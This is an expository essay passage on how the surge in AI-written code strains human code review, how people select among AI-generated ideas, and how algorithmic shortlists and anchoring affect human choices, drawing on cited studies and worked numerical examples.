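Most of the problems reviewers find are about maintainability. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) cites a study by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which 77% of the issues were of this kind, such as poor documentation, and 23% concerned what the program does, such as faulty logic. Functional defects may make up the smaller share because programmers remove most of them by testing before the review, rather than because reviewers overlook them.

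*A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that only about 1% of review comments address security. Files with a history of defects also often get less rigorous review than clean ones, so even experienced reviewers don't always focus on the riskier files.

*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes two studies that found a strong association between a project's review practices and its defects, although teams that review carefully may also write better code. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) discusses work by Porter and colleagues, who concluded that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found. A growing workload gives reviewers less time to use that expertise.

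### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

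The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the level of early 2025. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Some of the increase may have had causes other than AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimate that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46.

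The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the company turned to automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
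| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The growth in volume makes these percentages hard to interpret. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the earlier percentages apply to early 2025, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

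The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read code carefully and still approve it without comment, so the lack of comments doesn't prove that she was skimming.

### What a revert can reveal

The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. The share might have risen if overworked reviewers were letting more faulty code through. He and colleagues take the decline as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out problems that reverts fail to capture.

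A team reverts a change when someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and finds undoing the change easier than repairing it. This works well when a change crashes the program or breaks the payment page, because people usually notice within hours or days. It works less well for an error in a yearly billing run, because other code may depend on the faulty change by the time anyone notices, and the team will probably repair it instead.

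Some defects may never lead to a revert. A security hole causes no trouble for ordinary users and can remain until an attacker or an auditor finds it. Duplicated logic can also go unnoticed for years. Suppose an AI tool writes a second copy of a shop's discount calculation. Both copies give the right price until someone updates only one of them. If the team then reverts anything, it will be the update, not the duplicate. Code that is merely hard to understand slows down later work.

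Growing volume can also make the revert rate look lower than it is when reverts come late. Suppose a team reverts two of every 100 changes it merges, always six months after merging them. If the monthly volume doubles during those six months, the team will record only one revert for every 100 changes merged that month, even though the code is no better. The distortion is small if most reverts come within days.

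Even for faults that people notice quickly, the revert rate may barely rise when reviewing gets worse. Suppose 10 in every 100 changes contain a serious fault, reviewers who write comments catch half of the faults in the changes they review, and other reviewers catch none. When 39% of changes receive comments, about 8.0 faults per 100 changes get through review. When 21% do, about 9.0 get through. If one in ten of these faults leads to a revert, the revert rate rises from 0.8% to 0.9%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. But with 3.1 times as many changes, the total number of faults that get through would more than triple.

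In the company's data, pull requests with the AI label were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, meaning pull requests that undo an earlier change. The figure doesn't measure how often AI-written code is later undone, so it doesn't show that such code survives longer. Programmers may make most reverts without AI, since undoing a change requires no new code.

The researchers also looked for repairs by checking how often developers opened a bug fix in the same codebase within a week of a pull request. They did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-authored pull requests than after others, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. This check misses repairs by colleagues and any that came more than two weeks later. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold overall and new features 2.1-fold, but the data don't show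 how many of those fixes repaired recent AI-written code.

### Whether the reviewers' approval still means as much

Review at the company may still work, and people may have learned to save their effort for the changes that need it. An AI reviewer can point out routine problems first, leaving a colleague nothing to add. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments than others and were no less likely to get a human reviewer. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. The share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%, perhaps because reviewers became stricter or just because authors abandoned more of their own changes.

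Alternatively, approval may have become weaker evidence of quality. If reviewers had no attention to spare before the increase, the number of commented reviews would stay steady while silent approvals grew, which is what happened. Careful review also didn't get faster. Among merged pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge and at least about 73 hours in 2026. Overall delays fell because a smaller share of changes went through this kind of review.

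The steady revert rate doesn't show whether people are reviewing less carefully, because AI tools may now write better code or catch more faults. The company could find out by having someone with enough time recheck a random sample of changes approved without comment, or by planting known defects and seeing whether reviewers catch them. Whatever the defect rate, about a third of changes now reach no human reviewer, so review no longer spreads knowledge of those changes among colleagues.

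The number of reviews may not show how carefully people review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public codebases maintained by AI developers. People continued to review about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but they wrote fewer comments per changed line. They typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%.

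### What maintainers would reject

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a more direct test. It asked four maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project) to review 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects without being told who wrote each change. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that check whether a change fixes them. METR paid the maintainers by the hour and offered a bonus for high-quality reviews, so they had less reason to rush than most reviewers.

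The maintainers also judged 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which suggests that even experts with time to read often disagree about what is good enough. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as a full score. Even then, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. A reviewer who approves whatever passes the tests would accept all of these rejected changes, although some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke other code or didn't fix the issue.

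These rejection rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work today. The agents couldn't revise their changes in response to comments, as human contributors normally do, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers also couldn't run their usual automated checks.

Newer models still have trouble meeting maintainers' standards on difficult tasks. For the benchmark in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down their requirements in advance and marked some as *blockers*, which a change must meet before they would merge it. Blockers can include limits on which files a change may touch, as well as tests of what the program does.

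In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. For multi-line warnings, it used the function for the first line but printed the rest directly to the screen. Users would see the right text, so tests of the output would pass and nobody would have a reason to revert the change. But if a programmer later redirected warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there. The maintainer had classed this flaw as a reason to reject the change.

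Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in the October results, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all can still lose points for lesser flaws, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions must have passed every blocker, and the share may have been considerably higher. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how buyers compare such tools. The tasks are deliberately hard, so the scores don't show how often maintainers would reject an ordinary AI-written change.

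### When an AI reviews the code first

An AI that reads each change first might help reviewers who are short of time. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. They compared the period before each project used AI reviewers with two later periods, a first in which language models commented on changes and a second in which agents could also look up other parts of the project and run tools.

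Reviews became faster in many projects once agents took part. The average number of days to a decision, per thousand lines of code, fell by 2.5 from 8.5 in projects where AI review had spread gradually, and by 4.5 from 10.4 in projects that had adopted agents rapidly. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on language models before agents arrived.

Dividing by the number of lines may exaggerate the improvement. If a change grows from 100 lines to 200 and the decision still takes a day, the measure falls from ten days per thousand lines to five. But the share of reviews that took more than two days also declined, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

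Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality, but they looked for six warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes or missing explanations, and didn't count defects. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone and in 78% to 94% of those involving AI. Most of the difference came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. A team that runs one AI tool on every change will trigger that sign automatically, so the result is weak evidence of whether AI review lets more faulty code through.

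The conversations are better evidence of how people decide. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, an agent commonly summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. The reviewer may have been right, but an incorrect change could have looked just as reasonable.

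AI reviewers also seem to look for different problems than people do. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that 75.9% of comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, were about what the code does and 24.1% were about its long-term maintenance, almost the reverse of what Mäntylä and Lassenius found for people. AI and human reviewers could complement each other well, but a company that replaces its human reviewers may get less advice on maintenance. Developers rejected about 56% of CodeRabbit's comments in each category. Some of the rejected comments may have been right, since a hurried developer can also be a weak selector of advice.

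In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 78% of developers said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse. But the researchers found no evidence that AI review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with the volume of code. In *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), Kodus, which sells AI code review, gives figures showing 1.6 times as many reported problems per pull request in AI-written code as in human-written code. Kodus calls these problems bugs, although the count is not limited to confirmed bugs. Developers acted on only a third of Kodus's suggestions.

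### How gains shrink between writing and releasing code

Review is one of several steps between writing code and releasing it, and a speed-up in one step may not carry over to the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. These are the estimated combined effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

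| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each step combines what arrives from the previous step with human effort. How easily one can replace the other depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which they estimate at 0.25. This is low, so extra code is of little use without extra human work. If both inputs have equal weight, a standard formula for the output of one step is

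output = ((x⁻³ + h⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

where x is the work arriving from the previous step, h is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling x alone raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, while doubling both inputs would double it. (The equal weights are only for illustration.)

Slow review could explain part of the gap between pull requests and releases, but the study doesn't isolate its effect. Deciding what to release also takes time, and each release may contain more changes than before. The steepest drop, between lines of code and commits, happens before a reviewer sees the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review didn't limit output much, since merged pull requests per engineer rose 2.31-fold. The company kept up by merging more changes without human review.

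New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data don't show which explanation is right.

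## Choosing which AI-generated ideas to pursue

When code is easy to write, a software company's success depends more on choosing the right things to build. It has to choose before customers have seen any of the options, much as a research funder chooses among proposals before anyone has done the research. AI can give either of them hundreds of ideas in minutes.

### Why the best idea matters most

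*Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) points out that a company looking for new products is better off with one superb idea and 99 bad ones than with 100 good ones, because it loses little by discarding the bad ideas and can build a business on the superb one. A manufacturer, by contrast, would rather make 100 good units than one superb unit and 99 that it has to scrap.

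The quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and how widely their quality varies. Suppose a company gets ten ideas from each of two sources. The cautious source's ideas average 50 points with a standard deviation of 5, and the adventurous source's average 45 with a standard deviation of 15. If quality is normally distributed, the expected score of the best idea is about 58 points for the cautious source and 68 for the adventurous one.

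The company benefits from that best idea only if its selector recognises it. If her judgement correlates at only 0.2 with true quality, her pick averages 51.5 points from the cautious source and 49.6 from the adventurous one. The adventurous source is better only if the correlation exceeds about 0.32. The usual advice to seek wild ideas therefore assumes a fairly good selector.

Girotra and colleagues tested how well people recognise their best ideas. They asked groups of four students to invent products for the student market. Each group worked together for 30 minutes on one task, and on another its members spent the first ten minutes working alone. The groups then picked their five best ideas, and 41 business students with training in valuing new products rated the business value of all the ideas from 1 to 10:

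| | Together throughout | Alone first |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 12 | 28 |
| Average rating of all ideas | 4.52 | 4.79 |
| Average rating of the five best | 5.18 | 6.03 |
| Average rating of the five the group chose | 4.77 | 4.63 |

Groups whose members worked alone first produced more ideas and better top ideas, but they lost this advantage when they selected ideas. The five ideas they chose scored no better than their average idea. These averages come from separate statistical analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. The rating of the five best ideas is also somewhat inflated, because some ideas reached the top five through lucky ratings. But the groups' own rankings correlated only weakly with the outside ratings (below 0.2), which confirms that the groups were weak selectors.

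### What AI adds to the pool

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich later worked with three other researchers to study AI-generated ideas. Their paper, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), compared 200 student ideas from a 2021 course with 200 from GPT-4. All were for products that college students could buy for $50 or less. About 20 college-age Americans rated each idea on a five-step scale from "definitely would not purchase" (counted as 0%) to "definitely would purchase" (100%).

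The students' ideas averaged 40.4%. GPT-4's averaged 46.4% with the same instructions, and 49.3% when the researchers also showed it six successful ideas from earlier courses. GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas. Its writing style doesn't seem to explain the higher ratings, because ratings of the students' ideas barely changed when GPT-4 rewrote them in its own style.

But GPT-4's ideas were much more alike. The researchers used software to score how similar two ideas were in meaning, with 1 for identical ideas and about 0 for unrelated ones. Pairs of student ideas averaged 0.22, and pairs of GPT-4 ideas averaged 0.41 or 0.43, depending on the instructions. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, describe another case, in which people used ChatGPT to help invent a toy from a brick and a fan, and nine of them independently named theirs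 the "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

A selector gains little from a second version of the same idea. But ratings of GPT-4's ideas varied about as widely as ratings of the students' ideas, so the selector had both good and bad ideas to choose from. Most later models produced more varied ideas, although one kept proposing desk organisers. Mixing ideas from four companies' models raised variety to about the human level, and asking one model to write for randomly invented customers came close. Telling a model to make its ideas bolder reduced variety, partly because the model kept adding scents to the products.

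The ratings measure what people say they would buy. Terwiesch and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Kornish and Ulrich that found average purchase intent among target customers to be the best indicator of an idea's later value. But the best indicator can still be a poor one, and nobody made or sold these 400 products. People can say they would buy something without spending any money, and a short description can't show them defects such as a weak hinge.

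The ratings are noisy even as a measure of intentions. Different people rated the students' original ideas and the rewritten versions, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.53. If the rewriting made little difference, then when one panel rates an idea far above average, another panel will typically rate it only about half as far above average. A company that launches its top-rated idea can therefore expect less enthusiasm than it saw in the survey.

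### How well people choose from a pool

Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, asked psychology students to think of ways to improve teaching in their department and then choose the best ones. The students worked either alone or in groups of three. A trained rater scored all the ideas for originality and feasibility. Three students working alone produced a combined average of 13 ideas that were above average on both scales, compared with 4 for a group of three.

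The students chose ideas that were no better on these scales than the average of what they had produced. Groups with more good ideas didn't choose better ones either. The correlation between the number of good ideas and the quality of the choices was 0.02 for originality and 0.09 for feasibility. Yet the students rated their satisfaction with the chosen ideas at about 7 out of 9, so a selector's satisfaction is not a reliable sign of a good choice.

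In a second experiment, 30 students chose from ideas that other people had written, which is similar to choosing among AI-generated ideas. Telling half of them to look for originality and feasibility didn't improve their choices, even though those students reported paying more attention to both.

Video recordings from the first experiment show that many of the groups' discussions were about specific complaints, so these students may have been picking ideas that would solve their own problems rather than choosing at random. In later experiments with colleagues, Rietzschel found that people prefer feasible and desirable ideas to original ones. When participants were asked to choose creative ideas, they picked more original ones, but raters judged these less effective and the participants were less satisfied with them.

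Whether that preference is a mistake depends on the purpose of the idea. Originality may be essential in an art competition, but in the study by Terwiesch and colleagues, novelty was almost unrelated to purchase intent (correlation −0.08). The experiment by Girotra and colleagues measured business value directly, so it is better evidence that people choose product ideas badly.

The University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas* (2020) describes two experiments in which people who chose intuitively picked ideas that were more creative and original than the pool's average, while people who deliberated did not. But the intuitive choices were no more useful than the deliberate ones, so a company with a practical problem might gain little from choosing intuitively.

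### Creators and managers as forecasters

Circus managers, who have more experience choosing than students do, predicted the popularity of new acts no better than people with no circus background, according to Government Executive's *The Best Judge of An Employee's Ideas Isn’t a Boss, but Coworkers* (2016). The finding comes from Berg's *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (2016), which studied 339 people in the circus industry. Creators and managers predicted the success of new acts, and the general public then watched the acts on video.

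CU Management reports that the creators overrated their own acts but judged other people's more accurately than the managers did. A key reason was that the creators recognised the value of unusual acts. In *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* (Association for Psychological Science), Berg concludes that learning more about a field is unlikely to improve someone's forecasts and may make them worse. He advises companies not to separate creators and managers completely, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016).

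A company could apply this by letting its product designers choose among an AI's ideas, perhaps after trying to solve the problem themselves. As creators, they would be good at judging unusual ideas, and they wouldn't be tempted to favour their own. But AI-generated ideas may mislead designers in ways that a colleague's ideas don't, so the company would still have to check whether their choices were any better.

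### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Research funders also have to choose before the results are in. In an earlier study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they had researchers carry out 43 of these ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 24 from an AI agent and 19 from people. The researchers were each given a random idea on a topic of their choice, without knowing its source, and spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the results, also without knowing the source.

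| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before the experiments and lower afterwards on every measure.

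The human ideas' advantage afterwards depends on how the reviews are counted. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, but not on novelty. If each of the 43 ideas counts once, with its reviews averaged, none of the differences is significant. The second method is more suitable for comparing the two sources. Four reviews of one failed project mostly show that this project failed, so they are much weaker evidence about AI ideas in general than reviews of four different projects. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and this difference is significant even when each idea counts once.

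Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the score was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". After the experiments, reviewers could see when a method barely improved on a simpler one or needed too much computing. They also noticed missing comparisons that nobody had mentioned, although a careful reader could have spotted some of these from the proposals alone.

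Some AI proposals included impractical work. One relied on a dataset that didn't exist. One reviewer liked another proposal's plan to have native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers, but the researcher who carried it out used an AI judge to save time and money. A later reviewer criticised the lack of human judges. The same thing happened to six AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving those six out barely changes the results, so these changes explain little of the drop.

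### What a funder would have got

Suppose a funder had seen only the first ratings and had funded all 24 AI ideas and none of the human ones because the AI ideas scored higher. The projects would have averaged 3.41 overall, compared with 3.65 for picking at random from all 43 ideas and 3.97 for funding only the human ones. On the reviewers' scale, 3 means a clear rejection by a major AI conference and 4 means "ok but not good enough". The differences between these averages could be due to chance, but using the first ratings would have brought the funder no visible benefit.

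The ratings were no better at separating good AI ideas from bad ones. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for them could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, so the ratings may contain some information, but probably not much.

A funder looking for one excellent project might not mind a low average. Si and colleagues published eight randomly selected projects as examples. The five based on AI ideas scored between 2.3 and 5.0 overall, and the three based on human ideas scored between 3.0 and 5.3. Both sources produced projects well above their averages, but the first ratings were a poor way to find them.

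The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and current models may well produce better ideas. Better ideas wouldn't necessarily be easier to judge in advance, since the ratings were a poor guide to the human ideas too.

### Testing instead of choosing

If people can't predict which idea will work, an organisation can try several and keep the best. Suppose it has 20 ideas, a selector whose judgement has a correlation of 0.2 with true quality, and a test with a correlation of 0.8. On the bell-curve model, the results are:

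| Method | Quality of the final idea, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| The selector picks one of the 20 | 0.37 |
| Test four random ideas and keep the best | 0.82 |
| The selector picks four and the test decides | 1.07 |
| Test all 20 and keep the best | 1.49 |

Testing four ideas chosen at random gives a better result than having the selector pick one of all 20. But she can still help by choosing which four to test, because even slightly better candidates improve the result.

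The number of ideas worth testing depends on the cost of testing each one. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour, a bonus of $600 per project and $50 per review. That comes to roughly $2,900 per idea before computing costs, or $11,600 for four ideas and $58,000 for 20. Most organisations pay researchers more than $20 an hour. Si and colleagues suggest that AI agents could eventually run the experiments, although they considered the agents of 2025 too unreliable.

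A survey is much cheaper. Terwiesch and colleagues needed only about 200 respondents to get 20 ratings for each of their 400 ideas, because each person rated 40. A company could use such a survey to choose a few products to prototype.

Advertisements and headlines are easier to test properly, since a company can show each version to a random group of people and count the clicks. But small differences take many viewers to detect. Suppose 2% of people click on one advertisement and 2.4% would click on a better one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the company must show each version to about 21,000 people. Testing four versions takes about 84,000 viewers. A large news site may get that many within hours, but a small business such as a local bakery may never reach that number.

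A quick test may also measure the wrong thing. A misleading headline can get the most clicks but lose subscribers over the following year. The winner's measured result is also likely to be too high, as with the top-rated idea in a survey, so testing the winner again against the current version gives a more accurate estimate of its effect.

Some markets already test nearly everything by releasing it. Youngblood and colleagues describe research on Amazon, where the number of new books roughly tripled as authors began using AI. The average quality fell, but there were more moderately good books, and the estimated benefit to readers rose by about 7%. This works for books because an unread book does little harm. A hospital can't release 20 treatments and see which one patients prefer, so it has to rely on judgement and small trials for longer.

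## Shortlists and ranked lists made by an algorithm

An organisation that can't test all its options can let an algorithm narrow them down and leave the final choice to a person. Search engines have worked this way for decades. A user picks from about ten results after reading a title and a few lines about each, and never sees most of the other pages. Researchers have studied such choices for much longer than choices among AI outputs, sometimes by changing the ranking without telling the people choosing.

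### Search results in a secretly changed order

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of students who used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first much more often.

The first result may simply have been better. In a second phase with 22 students, the researchers therefore swapped the top two results for one group and reversed the whole page for another. Nobody suspected anything. Separate judges then ranked the results by how promising their descriptions looked. In the normal and swapped groups, there were 60 cases in which the judges preferred one of the top two results and the student clicked only one of them:

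| | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|
| First result more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Second result more relevant | 15 | 9 |

The students nearly always chose the better result when it came first, but only 9 times out of 24 when it came second. They chose the better result 43 times in all, compared with 36 for someone who always clicked the first, so they weren't just following the order. These figures are rough because there were so few students.

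Following the order can be reasonable. In the normal group, the judges preferred the first result in 36 of the 56 cases where they had a preference, and a search engine also uses information that a short description doesn't show. After the swap, this sensible habit led to worse choices. The programmer in the HILDE study who usually took the first suggestion may have had a similar habit, with less reason to trust the order.

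Students who saw the reversed page read more descriptions, and the average position of the result they clicked moved down from 2.7 to 4.0. But when they clicked in the top half of the page, they chose less relevant results than the other groups did. *In Google we trust*, a later paper by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, who were largely the same researchers, also found that students examined poor rankings more closely but still did less well. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) placed the result that people needed at different positions. When it was low on the page, people searched longer and found it less often, especially when looking for a fact rather than a particular website.

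Position mattered less in 2016, when Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the earlier design with 25 students in Germany for *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. Google's top result got up to 80% of first clicks in its normal place, about 55% in second place and about 50% at the bottom of the page. Relevance influenced clicks more than position did. But most of the students were studying library and information management or a related subject, so they may have been unusually good at searching. They also rated the results after choosing, and may have given higher ratings to those they had clicked.

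Because of position bias, a choice that goes against the ranking is more informative than one that follows it. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, they probably considered the second and liked it less. Joachims and colleagues found that such inferences matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time in the first phase, compared with 90% agreement between two judges.

### Visible popularity and the number of options

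Many lists also show how popular each option is. In the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others belonged to one of eight separate groups and could also see how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song.

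In one experiment, showing people download counts widened the gap between popular and unpopular songs, and the most popular songs differed from group to group. The best songs, as measured by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in popularity. The counts had a stronger effect when the researchers also sorted the songs by downloads. If an AI tool shows how many colleagues chose each candidate, a high count may therefore depend heavily on what the first few people chose.

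The evidence on the number of options is less consistent. The theory of *choice overload* predicts that people with too many options will choose worse, feel less satisfied or not choose at all. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. In 2015, Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that choice overload does occur in some conditions, for example when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want.

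These results are compatible, since harm in some situations and benefits in others can average out to zero. Four long patches are harder to compare than four jams, so a weak selector of code may well be in one of the harmful situations. But most of this research concerns consumer products, where no option is objectively right, so it provides little evidence of how many wrong answers people would accept.

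### How many items an algorithm should show

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) analyzed list length mathematically in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*. An algorithm ranks n items and shows its top k to a person, who picks one. The algorithm decides alone if k is 1, and the person decides alone if k equals n. The pick counts as a success only if it is the best of the n items.

Both the person and the algorithm make mistakes, which the researchers describe with the *Mallows model*. In this model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of items it puts in the wrong order. Its probability is

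e^(−φd) / Z

where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ is the ranker's accuracy, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. If φ is 0, every ranking is equally likely. If φ is 1, each additional wrong pair makes a ranking about 2.7 times less likely. With three items, of which A is the best and C the worst, the probabilities for φ = 1 are:

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
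|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 48.6% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 17.9% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 17.9% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 6.6% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 6.6% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 2.4% |

This algorithm ranks A first 66.5% of the time and among its top two 91.0% of the time. If it shows its top two items to an equally accurate person who judges them independently of the algorithm, she picks A 69.3% of the time, more often than she or the algorithm would alone.

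The person *rescues* a task when she picks A and the algorithm had ranked it second. She *spoils* a task when she rejects A and the algorithm had ranked it first. Both are measured against taking the algorithm's first choice. The next table shows both counts, including those for a fully anchored person, who treats the algorithm's order as the truth.

| Out of 100 tasks (rounded) | Independent person | Fully anchored person |
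|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's first choice is right | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Rescued by the person | 18.6 | 6.6 |
| Spoiled by the person | 15.9 | 17.9 |
| Person's pick is right | 69.3 | 55.2 |

When the list contains A and B, the independent person does no better on average than the algorithm. They are equally good at telling these two apart, so she makes the algorithm's choice worse as often as she corrects it. Her whole gain comes from lists with A and C. C is on such a list only because the algorithm wrongly ranked it above B, so the algorithm's ranking is less reliable than usual. The algorithm ranks A above C on 73% of these lists, while the person, whose judgement is independent of that mistake, prefers A on 84%.

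She also does better than if she chose from all three items. She loses six tasks in 100 because the algorithm leaves out A when she would have picked it, but gains almost nine because the algorithm removes the item she would have wrongly preferred.

Donahue and colleagues proved that when an algorithm shortlists two items from any larger set and a person picks one, they do better together than either would alone, provided that the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and rank the items independently. Simulations with another common model of noisy rankings gave similar results.

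### When one party is more accurate

A less accurate partner can still help, but the benefit depends on who makes the final choice. Suppose φ is 1.2 for the person and 1 for the algorithm. Alone, the person is right 71.8% of the time and the algorithm 66.5%, and together they are right 72.8% of the time. If the two values are reversed, the pair is right only 70.8% of the time, and the organisation would do better to use the algorithm alone. The person's accuracy matters more here because the person has to recognise the best item, while the algorithm only has to get it onto the list, which even a mediocre algorithm usually does.

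A much weaker selector lowers accuracy more. If her φ is 0.3, she is right 43.7% of the time alone and 53.5% with a shortlist from the same algorithm (φ = 1). She could truthfully say that the algorithm helped her a great deal, but its first choice would have been right 66.5% of the time, so her involvement lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points.

### Why anchoring is so harmful in this model

The fully anchored person does worse than the algorithm because her disagreements with it contain no information about which item is best. She prefers the second item 27% of the time, whether or not the first is right. Since the first item is right far more often than the second, she replaces a right item with a wrong one more often than the reverse. Donahue and colleagues proved that this happens for any level of accuracy and any list with more than one item.

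The theorem depends on a particular kind of anchoring, in which the person tries to follow the algorithm but makes random errors. A person who always accepted the first item would match the algorithm at 66.5%.

Partial anchoring is probably more common. The model represents it by replacing d, the number of wrong pairs, with a weighted average:

(1 − w) × pairs that differ from the true order + w × pairs that differ from the algorithm's order

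With three items and φ = 1, a weight w of only a quarter lowers the joint result to 66.1%, slightly below the algorithm's. In simulations with five items, the person and the algorithm could still do better together than either did alone if the anchoring was weak or the list was short. Showing fewer items may therefore help people who rely heavily on the order.

Even without anchoring, a person's judgment may not be independent of an algorithm's. If both learned from the same sources, they may make the same mistakes, and hiding the algorithm's ranking from the person doesn't prevent that.

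### Shortlists with a chosen chance of containing the right label

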